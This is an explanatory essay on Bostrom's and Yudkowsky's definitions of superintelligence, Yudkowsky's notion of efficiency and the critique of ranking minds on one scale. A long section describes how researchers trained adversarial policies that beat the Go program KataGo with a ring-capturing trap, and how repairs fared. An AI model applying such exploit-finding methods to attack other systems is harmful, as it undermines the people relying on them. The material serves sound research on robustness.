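# Superintelligence as better than humans in every respect: Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's definition and its critics

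## How Bostrom and Yudkowsky define superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of any human. The word applies to any such mind, whatever it runs on, but most writers who use it are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI). Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have shaped how people discuss the idea. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he published a book on the subject in 2014. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. Both warn that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could drive humanity extinct.

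Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin their argument by comparing humans with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger, but their fate now depends mostly on what people do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) attributes this to a modest human advantage in general intelligence, which led to language, technology and complex societies and compounded over generations. By the same reasoning, machines with a similar advantage over humans could gain control over humanity's fate.

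Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe superintelligence as a mind far better than humans at all, or virtually all, kinds of thinking. Critics object that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, that evolution has never produced an organism that is best at everything, and that real AI systems excel at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy. Whether such an objection succeeds often depends on the exact wording it targets, and Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's wordings differ more than their shared reputation suggests.

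A *domain* is a class of problems in which one can compare performances, such as chess, theorem proving or persuasion. A *capability profile* lists a mind's performance level in each domain. A pocket calculator's level is very high in arithmetic and very low elsewhere. A good family doctor performs fairly well in almost every domain and very well in a few. Each definition of superintelligence is a condition on a mind's capability profile.

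*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, replying to Bostrom in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), defines it as the capacity to perform any intellectual task that a human performs. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found so many incompatible definitions in use that they drew up a taxonomy in *Unsocial Intelligence*. The entry *general intelligence* on the reference site Arbital gives a reason to distinguish generality from human-level ability. People have special mental equipment for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another, and a mind without that equipment might think far more generally than a chimpanzee and still be weaker than a person. On any of these accounts, AGI falls short of superintelligence, which must be far more capable than humans.

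### The wordings in order

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine.

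The word "all" matters in Good's argument because a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity must, by definition, surpass them in machine design. Good therefore needs no further evidence on that point. If the definition said "nearly all", someone would have to show that machine design is not one of the exceptions.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among these fields he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open whether it runs on a digital computer, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it has conscious experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they do many things worse than a single brain does; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with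 the scientific community.

A decade later, the website Edge asked a number of thinkers what would change everything. In his three-page answer, *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) described a generally intelligent mind that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". He dropped "practically" from his earlier definition and added "significant". He used "intelligence" to mean the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. He also repeated Good's argument about the last invention, reasoning that a superintelligence would, by definition, be much better at inventing than people are.

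Most later writers quote the wording in Bostrom's 2014 book, where he "tentatively" defines a superintelligence as a mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". From here on, the word superintelligence has this meaning unless another author's wording is being discussed. Thirty pages later, Bostrom gives a looser definition, under which an intellect must "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains", and admits that it is still quite vague.

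Requiring a machine to surpass humans in "virtually all" domains is much stricter than requiring it to do so in "many very general" ones. A machine that outdid every living scientist, engineer, lawyer and strategist but was hopeless at comforting a child or judging a poem would probably count as superintelligent under the looser version, but might not under the stricter one. Agar quotes the looser version before arguing that Bostrom exaggerates the danger, while *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, treats "virtually all domains of interest" as the familiar concept.

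"Of interest" narrows the claim again. Bostrom does not say whose interest counts, but a remark later in the book strongly suggests that he means human interest. He says that a zebrafish's intelligence suits its ecological needs very well, but that he is concerned with complex cognitive tasks that matter to humans. On that reading, a system could navigate a coral reef less well than a fish and still be a superintelligence.

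Yudkowsky's definition is stricter. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky 2016), an Arbital entry he edited with others, requires a superintelligence to be "strongly superhuman", or failing that "optimal", across all cognitive domains. He quotes Good's sentence as a definition of the same concept. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones.

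In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use the term artificial superintelligence for an AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". They also give a fuller definition: a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and "steering" (bringing about a chosen outcome), wherever there is room to do substantially better than people do. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they assume that neither individual humans nor real-world groups of humans can compete with a superintelligence "in any practically important domain". They place superintelligence at the far end of "superhuman" AI, a wider class that might include AIs only mildly smarter than top humans, though they mostly use the two words interchangeably in the book.

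| Wording | How much better | Better than whom | In how many domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | any one person, however clever | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 paper | "much smarter" | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2009 essay | "vastly outperforms" | the best human brains | every significant cognitive domain |
| Bostrom, 2014 book, main wording | "greatly exceeds" | humans, without further detail | virtually all domains of interest |
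| Bostrom, 2014 book, looser wording | "greatly outperform" | the best current human minds | many very general cognitive domains |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 entry | a significant margin, or optimal play | all humans, and human groups | all cognitive domains |
| MIRI, *The Problem* | "substantially surpasses" | humans, without further detail | all capacities |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 book | "exceeds"; in the fuller version, much more capable | every human | almost every mental task |
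| If Anyone Builds It, online supplement | "vastly outstrips" | individuals and real-world groups | every practically important domain |

### Where the wordings differ

None of the writers in the table quantifies how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. Yudkowsky and Soares call their definitions very rough but good enough for their book. Bostrom trusts readers to interpret the word "much" sensibly in one of his definitions. All three therefore already concede the vagueness that a critic might complain of, but conceding it does not make it harmless.

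It matters which humans a superintelligence is compared with. Good's machine surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, so it must beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best negotiator at negotiation and the best translator at translation. No human has ever matched the top performers in every domain. Bostrom's main wording in the 2014 book mentions only "humans", which could be taken to mean typical ones. His looser wording, which refers to the "best current human minds", rules out that reading.

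Outperforming a group is harder than outperforming each of its members individually. A machine might do better than every living physicist and still do worse than the physics profession, whose members share laboratories, divide the work and catch each other's errors. Good does not mention groups. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence should almost always have estimates that no human or human group could predictably improve on, and plans that no human could predictably improve on. Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, referring in their book to machine intelligence "smarter than humanity collectively".

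People often summarise superintelligence as being better than humans in every respect. This fits Yudkowsky's Arbital entry if "every respect" means every cognitive respect and allows for ties where no better performance is possible. It fits MIRI's text more closely, since "all capacities" has no qualifier. But it overstates Bostrom's book, where "virtually all" and "of interest" both allow exceptions, and "many very general" suggests that he did not mean everything. It also overstates the 2025 book, which uses "almost every". A single domain in which machines will always trail humans would be a counterexample to MIRI's wording but not to Bostrom's.

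Some respects, such as energy efficiency, fall outside all of the definitions. MIRI grants that computer hardware currently uses energy far less efficiently than brains do, but does not count this against superintelligence. Bostrom likewise measures cognitive performance, regardless of the resources the machine uses.

### Yudkowsky's five levels of performance

To say that a machine is superhuman in a domain, one needs a way of grading performance there. Yudkowsky distinguishes five levels. From the bottom up they are:

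- **Subhuman** (or infrahuman): worse than most humans.
- **Par-human**: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- **Weakly superhuman**: better than every human most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- **Strongly superhuman**: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- **Optimal**: as good as anything could possibly be.

Chess programs have passed through most of these levels. Early ones lost to ordinary club players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a match. It lost one game, so it roughly fits the description "weakly superhuman". Today's best programs are far stronger than any human, though nobody can show that they play perfectly. The boundaries between levels are not sharp. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that there was no exact day on which AIs began to play chess at a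 human level.

The top level, "optimal", compares the machine with the best possible performance, whereas the other four compare it with people. In easy domains, people already achieve the best possible performance. Yudkowsky's example is tic-tac-toe, where any careful adult can force at least a draw, so a superintelligence playing the abstract game optimally can only draw against such a player.

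Under Yudkowsky's definition, in every domain a superintelligence must either perform well above the best human or perform as well as possible. The second option is needed because of games like tic-tac-toe, which the best humans already play optimally. No machine can outperform them there, so if the definition required a machine to be well above the best human in every domain, nothing could count as superintelligent.

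Nothing can outplay humans at tic-tac-toe, because people can already play it perfectly. Bostrom's definition allows for this because "virtually all" permits a few exceptions, though he gives no reason for them. The fuller version of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 definition covers only problems where substantial improvement is possible. MIRI's "all capacities" allows no exceptions, so taken literally it describes something that cannot exist. It is fair to read it as shorthand for Yudkowsky's condition.

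Yudkowsky adds that in a real game of tic-tac-toe against a person, a superintelligence that badly wanted to win might sabotage its opponent. Humans can already play the abstract game perfectly, but a player in a real game can do many things besides mark the board. How the domain is defined can therefore determine whether a machine could do better than humans.

A program can be strongly superhuman at chess without being a superintelligence, because it may have almost no ability in any other domain. Bostrom gives the example of Deep Fritz, a strong chess program of the 2000s, and allows the word "superintelligence" for a narrow system only with an explicit label, as in "engineering superintelligence". MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, which pursues a win relentlessly, changes its plans when an opponent blocks them and calculates many moves ahead. MIRI regards such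 goal-directed behaviour as close to necessary for superintelligence but plainly insufficient, because Stockfish can apply it only to chess.

### Bostrom's three forms

Systems with many different abilities could satisfy Bostrom's definition, so he divides superintelligence into three forms according to whether the advantage comes from speed, the number of minds working together, or quality of thought.

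A *speed superintelligence* can do whatever a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation that copies a brain closely enough to think as it does. Running at ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A sufficiently patient human could have had any idea this mind has, but the mind would finish far more work by a given date, which would be enough to make it superior in most practical domains.

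A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This is a demanding standard because Bostrom counts firms, scientific communities and, loosely, humankind as a whole as cognitive systems. He imagines MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communications and a million times Earth's current population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts its civilization as a loosely integrated superintelligence.

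MegaEarth is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's 1998 paper, in which he excluded the scientific community because it is not an intellect and no one can converse with it in real time. Both objections still apply if the population is a million times larger. By 2014 he had evidently decided that a large enough collective could count as an intellect of sorts, and that the words "virtually all" allowed an exception for slow conversation.

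Bostrom fixes the threshold at the level of performance in the early twenty-first century, so it would not rise if people became much cleverer or much better organised. He observes that present-day humanity might come close to collective superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the population was at most a thousandth of its present size.

A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom explains "qualitatively" by pointing to other animals, because he does not think a lack of speed or numbers can fully explain their limits. He also points to people with narrow cognitive deficits. Someone with congenital amusia, for example, cannot recognise a simple tune but may be normal in most other ways. Such cases suggest to him that certain talents depend on specialised circuitry, and that there may be other talents that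 no human has. He writes that people would become superintelligent if they gained a new set of mental modules as valuable as those behind complex language.

This fits poorly with Bostrom's own definition. *At least as fast* permits a mind that is no faster than a person, and nothing in "qualitatively smarter" requires it to do better at tasks people already perform. An online reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, concludes that such a system could manage what humans cannot "without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do". The wording is the guide's, but Bostrom's example of the new modules leads to much the same conclusion. A woman who acquired one extraordinary new talent but cooked, argued, played chess and did sums exactly as before would not greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest.

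Bostrom could reasonably answer that language made people better at hunting, toolmaking, teaching and trade, and that a new talent of comparable generality might likewise improve most other abilities. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about what the talent would do. A system whose new talent helped with only a few kinds of problem would still fit his description of quality superintelligence, but not his general definition of superintelligence. His looser wording, "many very general cognitive domains", fits quality superintelligence better.

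Bostrom compares the three forms by their *direct reach*, meaning what each can do as it stands, and finds that there may be no definite ordering. Speed superintelligence suits long chains of sequential steps. Collective superintelligence suits problems that split into parts which separate workers can solve and check. Quality superintelligence is "in some vague sense" the most capable, because some problems may require a kind of understanding that more speed or more workers cannot supply; he doubts that an office full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*. The three forms have the same *indirect reach*, since any one of them could in time build the others. Bostrom notes that present-day humans have it too, provided that they can eventually build some form of superintelligence.

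### Limits of the claim

All of these definitions allow for a superintelligence with limits. Yudkowsky writes that it would have them if physical law is anything like what physicists now believe. It would presumably not be infinitely smart or fast. It might be unable to state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, and it could not bring about some outcomes that can be described in words. He also warns against taking comfort in these limits, since a supernova is not infinitely hot either, yet a flame-retardant suit gives no protection against one.

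The concept does not include goodness, and Bostrom's treatment of wisdom has changed. In 1998 he listed general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. In his 2014 book he defines wisdom as getting the important things approximately right, and says that a collective superintelligence need not have it. He imagines a huge, superbly coordinated organisation of knowledge workers that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but that neglects to guard against existential risks and collapses after a short period of explosive growth. He would still count it as a superintelligence if its problem-solving ability was high enough.

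Physical limits can constrain a superior mind more than an ordinary one. Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet plane. Bostrom calculates that for a mind running at a million times human speed, sending itself around the world at the speed of light would feel about as long as the flight feels to a human passenger. Such minds might have to move into the same building if they needed to talk often.

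## What being better in every cognitive domain would require

Taken literally, "all cognitive domains" includes tasks that leave no room for improvement and tasks designed so that a particular machine must fail. Both kinds look artificial, though the second has a real counterpart in Go, where a strong amateur has beaten programs that normally outclass the world's best players.

### Tasks with a ceiling

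In tic-tac-toe, a machine can at best tie with a careful adult. Draughts (checkers) also has a ceiling, which computers reached in 2007, according to the Arbital entry *Relative ability*. People still make mistakes at draughts, so a perfect player is superhuman.

Whether a task has a ceiling can depend on what one measures. Given enough time, a competent adult can multiply two three-digit numbers correctly, and no machine can be more correct. If speed also counts, a computer can do better because it can multiply them billions of times faster.

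A machine can also be better than humans without being either "far better" or "optimal". If the best proofreader catches 998 of every thousand misprints and a machine catches 999, the machine is only slightly better and still not optimal. Under a strict reading of Yudkowsky's definition, this machine would not be a superintelligence, whatever else it could do. Someone who counted misses might reply that the machine makes half as many mistakes, which seems like a considerable margin. The fuller wording in Yudkowsky and Soares's book avoids the problem because it covers only tasks with room for substantial improvement.

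### Tasks built from the machine's own answers

Imagine a program that has to guess each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s before seeing it. Its rule is to guess whichever symbol has come up more often so far, and to guess 0 if there is a tie. Anyone who knows the rule can defeat the program by always writing the opposite of its next guess:

| String so far | Program's guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
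| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The string is 101010…, which is easy to continue, but the program gets every symbol wrong. A better program might guess 0 for the first two symbols and then repeat whatever came two places earlier. It gets only the first symbol of 101010… wrong. But taking the opposite of each of its guesses gives 11001100…, and it gets every symbol of that string wrong.

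Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proved that this trick works against every predictor that a computer can run. If p(x₁…xₙ) is the predictor's guess after n symbols, the sequence that defeats it is x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on. Each symbol is the opposite of the guess, so p is never right.

The sequence need not be very complex. Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A program can generate this one by running p and writing the opposite of each prediction, which takes only a few more instructions than p itself. Guessing at random doesn't help p much. The program can estimate which symbol p is less likely to guess and write that one, so p does about as well as a coin toss.

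Every such sequence is easy for some other predictor, since a program that can generate the sequence can also produce its next symbol. If each sequence counts as a domain, no machine can be best in all of them. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal, eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly, a property that *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls universal reliability. Legg's proof does not apply to Solomonoff induction because no computer can run it.

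A person looking only at the symbols probably could not do better than a powerful machine on the sequence that defeats it. Legg showed that, for any chosen level of complexity, some predictor can learn every sequence up to that level, given unlimited time and data. The sequence that defeats such a predictor must lie above that level, and if that level is very high, a person would see no pattern. But a person with a copy of the machine could get every symbol right by running the copy and writing the opposite of each guess. If the original machine were told this rule, it could explain why its next answer would be wrong, but the answer would still be wrong.

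"All cognitive domains" has to exclude tasks in which the right answer depends on the machine's own answer. The exclusion seems fair if people fail such tasks too, but whether they do depends on how the task is defined, even though the string of symbols to predict may be the same. If each guesser has to predict a symbol chosen to contradict their own guess, everyone scores zero, so zero is the best possible score and the machine counts as optimal. If everyone has to predict a symbol chosen to contradict this machine's guess, a person with a copy of the machine beats it.

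Legg's results also limit what anyone could prove about a very general machine. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about as complex as those sequences. Above a certain complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of mathematical system, no proof within the system can show that a particular program has this ability. He extended the limits to programs that learn to act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded.

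### How finely to divide the domains

Every machine fails in some domains if a domain can be as small as predicting one sequence, but a good average can hide all of those failures if the domain is as large as "prediction". Similarly, Go could count as a single domain, or Go against a stranger could be separate from Go against an opponent who has spent months studying the program.

Whether a system is better than humans in a domain can also depend on whether cost counts. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model long since overtaken by newer ones. It scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles, while paid online workers averaged about 64%. But it tried each puzzle 1,024 times and generated 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of text) in all, whereas a person could solve the puzzles for about $5 each. It was better than the workers at solving the puzzles but worse at solving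 them cheaply. Bostrom's definition leaves out cost, which is legitimate, but an employer would probably include it.

The words "virtually all" do not remove the difficulty. Every computable predictor fails on infinitely many sequences, because one can start with any finite string and then continue it with the opposite of the predictor's guesses. Most useful predictors also succeed on infinitely many. Whether a predictor succeeds on virtually all sequences is therefore undefined until someone specifies how much weight each sequence carries.

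### Bodies and being human

The word "cognitive" excludes running and swimming, but much skilled work combines thought with movement. A machine without hands might know more about surgery than any surgeon and still be unable to tie a suture. One could treat the missing hands as missing equipment and judge only the machine's decisions, just as one could still respect the judgement of a surgeon with two broken arms. This works only if one can separate deciding from doing, which is harder in pottery or physiotherapy.

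Other tasks depend on who does them. A widow can tell another widow that she has been through the same thing, but a machine that said so would be lying. The machine could still make the second widow feel better, perhaps more effectively than the first widow could, but it could not console her as someone who has also lost a husband. Similarly, nobody can be better than a woman at settling what she will order for dinner, because her own decision makes the answer right.

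Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes some of these cases. Few adults care who is better at tic-tac-toe, and hardly anyone needs a machine to predict the opposite of its own guesses. The phrase doesn't exclude the Go case as easily, because a player who wants to beat a program is very interested in the positions it misjudges, just as a burglar would be interested in the mistakes of an AI that guards a bank. It also doesn't easily exclude consolation, because people care a great deal about who consoles them.

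Bostrom gives no rule for choosing domains or deciding how large they are, so whoever uses his definition must decide both. This does little harm if they list the domains before testing the machine, but if they choose afterwards, they can make almost any capable machine pass or fail.

### Efficiency

Yudkowsky also uses a different standard, which compares what a machine does with the best corrections people can offer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. Yudkowsky expects almost any superintelligence to be efficient relative to all humans.

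*Epistemic efficiency* means that a person who knows the agent's estimate of a quantity cannot say in which direction it is likely to be wrong. If x is the true value and x̂ is the estimate, one way to write this is E[x − x̂ | x̂] = 0, where E is the average according to that person's beliefs. The agent may still make large errors. It might miscount the hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should be able to say beforehand that its figure will be 10% too high, because the agent could have used the same reasoning and would already have lowered its figure.

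The closest everyday comparison to an efficient agent's estimates is the price of a heavily traded share. Under the efficient-markets hypothesis, such prices already reflect public information, so people cannot use that information to predict large short-term movements. Prices sometimes jump or crash, and in that sense the market was wrong. But someone who claims to repeatedly predict 10% monthly changes in the shares of big American companies is almost certainly mistaken. Arbital recommends at least as much scepticism towards anyone who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates.

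If people can see that one plan open to an *instrumentally efficient* agent would, on average, get it more of what it wants than another, they should expect the agent not to follow the worse plan.

The usual illustration is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will build a factory that makes a million paperclips, and a listener thinks of a way to make two million. The listener should reject the prediction, but she should not be sure that the AI will adopt her plan, because there may be a better one that no human has thought of. If the AI builds the factory after all, she should suspect that the factory was better than it looked or that her plan had a flaw.

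The comparison with share prices fails here because markets do not choose plans. Arbital observes that nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market and get back a reactor design that no human could improve. Companies do choose plans, but Arbital does not count them as superintelligences because people can often see that they have chosen badly. For example, a company's share price may rise as soon as it fires a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years.

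The sequences in Legg's proof are also a problem for efficiency, because someone with a copy of the predictor knows the direction of every error in advance. The machine can't correct this bias, as we would normally expect a very intelligent machine to do, because any correction changes the right answer. The definition of efficiency must therefore make the same exclusion for tasks that depend on the machine's own answers.

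Efficiency is relative to an observer, so a machine can be efficient for most people before it is efficient for everyone. If a modern chess program makes a move that looks foolish to a casual player, that player should conclude that the move is good. The two Arbital entries differ slightly about stronger players. According to the entry on efficiency, chess programs have not reached the point where every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. *Relative ability* rates them as roughly efficient in 2016, when teams of a human and a computer were starting to lose to computers alone.

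Yudkowsky applied the idea to Go in March 2016, during the match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote: "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." AlphaGo won the match 4–1, but after its strange play in the game it lost, he added that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post. He now called the program "superhuman with bugs", because he thought most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid. He also suggested that machines might spend longer than he had expected in a "Kasparov Window", in which they are partly superhuman but people can still learn to exploit their flaws.

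### How researchers beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such flaws in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions.

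The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed and trained the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The adversary could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but had no access to the network's internal settings. It first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

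Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This trick depended on the scoring rules, and the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule. They then trained a new adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

This second adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against an unprotected KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which would take a powerful home computer over an hour per move.

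The adversary wins by placing a small group of stones where KataGo will surround them with a ring, then surrounding and capturing that ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Even fairly weak human players can see how to defend such a position.

The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, the project's record of these matches. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary, so these players cannot be ranked by who beats whom.

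Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the trap by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on an online Go server. The program used a version of KataGo. He captured the ring in the game he lost too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

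David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post. A group of stones survives only while it has empty points next to it, called liberties. Wu suspected that KataGo's network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. On a ring of stones, the totals could circulate, so the network would count the same liberties several times and judge a doomed group to be safe. Large rings probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so KataGo had few chances to learn to judge them correctly.

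### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against one later version. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against a retrained KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

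Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on newer versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the usual type of neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

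| Repair | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
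| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which did not use a ring, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from recapturing. The vision transformer's defeats are evidence against Wu's view that the type of network is partly to blame. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never come across its blind spots.

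Defending against a known attack took little computing power, and some new attacks worked much less well when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually succeed, though in their nine-round experiment training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. None of the repaired programs met their standard of human robustness, which requires that nobody can make a program lose through a blunder a human would not make.

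### Was KataGo superhuman?

KataGo's record against people in ordinary games is superhuman, but it fails both tests of efficiency. Someone who knows the trap can tell that KataGo's 99% estimate is much too high as soon as the ring starts to close. They can also name a better plan, which is to defend the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere, which gives it a lower chance of winning.

Superhuman average performance therefore does not imply efficiency, and may not even be strong evidence of it. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. The ring positions, which a human could have handled easily, hardly ever came up.

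One might object that a computer found the trap, so Pelrine's wins do not show that a human outplayed KataGo. The forum post's author answers that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. In *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, an online discussion of Pelrine's games, some participants suspect that a human champion would also have blind spots if an opponent could replay the same champion millions of times. Others point out that a person remembers a defeat, while a fixed program will keep losing to the same trick until someone retrains it. These arguments bear on whether the contest was fair to KataGo, but they do not show that KataGo is efficient. Efficiency depends on whether people can foresee a machine's errors, regardless of the errors people make themselves.

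A defender of Yudkowsky's view might answer that KataGo was never superhuman in the relevant domain, which is Go against any opponent, including one who has studied the program. This is also the position in the forum post's title. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, instead suggests the term "typically superhuman", and Wu says that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

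Yudkowsky's description of AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs" suggests a different answer. *Relative ability* likewise allows a program with strange weak spots to be strongly superhuman without being efficient. On this view, KataGo was superhuman at Go, and its defeats show only that it lacked the efficiency a superintelligence would have.

The first answer risks making the definition circular. If every human victory proves that the machine was not superhuman in the relevant domain, no result could count against the claim that superhuman machines are efficient. A commenter on Arbital's entry derives efficiency from the definition more openly. The commenter argues that if a human could predict a superintelligence's error, the superintelligence could predict it too and would correct it, because it is by definition better than humans at predicting its own errors. This argument works only if "all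 domains" includes finding one's own mistakes, and even then it fails for Legg's sequences, where finding the mistake does not help.

Yudkowsky can define "superintelligence" to include efficiency, but the definition gives no reason to expect that very capable AI will be efficient. The reply to critics on Arbital's page calls such efficiency "extremely plausible" given enough raw cognitive power. The Go experiments give some reason for doubt, since KataGo kept losing even with far more search and after several rounds of retraining. But KataGo can only play Go, and it cannot study its defeats or read a paper about its weaknesses. An AI that was better than people at finding flaws in software might well find its own flaws before people did.

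People can avoid the circularity by agreeing on the domain, the opponents and their preparation before a contest begins. KataGo is superhuman if the opponents are professionals who have never heard of the trap, but not if they include a strong amateur who has studied the adversary's games.

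## Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale

KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary that a novice can beat, so no single number predicts which of these players will win. Some critics think that minds in general are like this, and that the idea of superintelligence therefore makes no sense. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence would have to be far above humans on a single scale of intelligence.
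2. No such scale exists.
3. So "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and neither does "superintelligence".

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against ranking minds on a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a well-known 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He objects that Bostrom depicts intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, so that imagining a greater intelligence only requires turning up the volume. Kelly compares this picture to the old idea of evolution as a ladder. He thinks a mind is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless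 concept".

Kelly criticizes the *linear model of intelligence*, the assumption that all minds can be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel also criticize this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They point out that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence needs such a scale, because a graph of that growth must have a quantity on its vertical axis.

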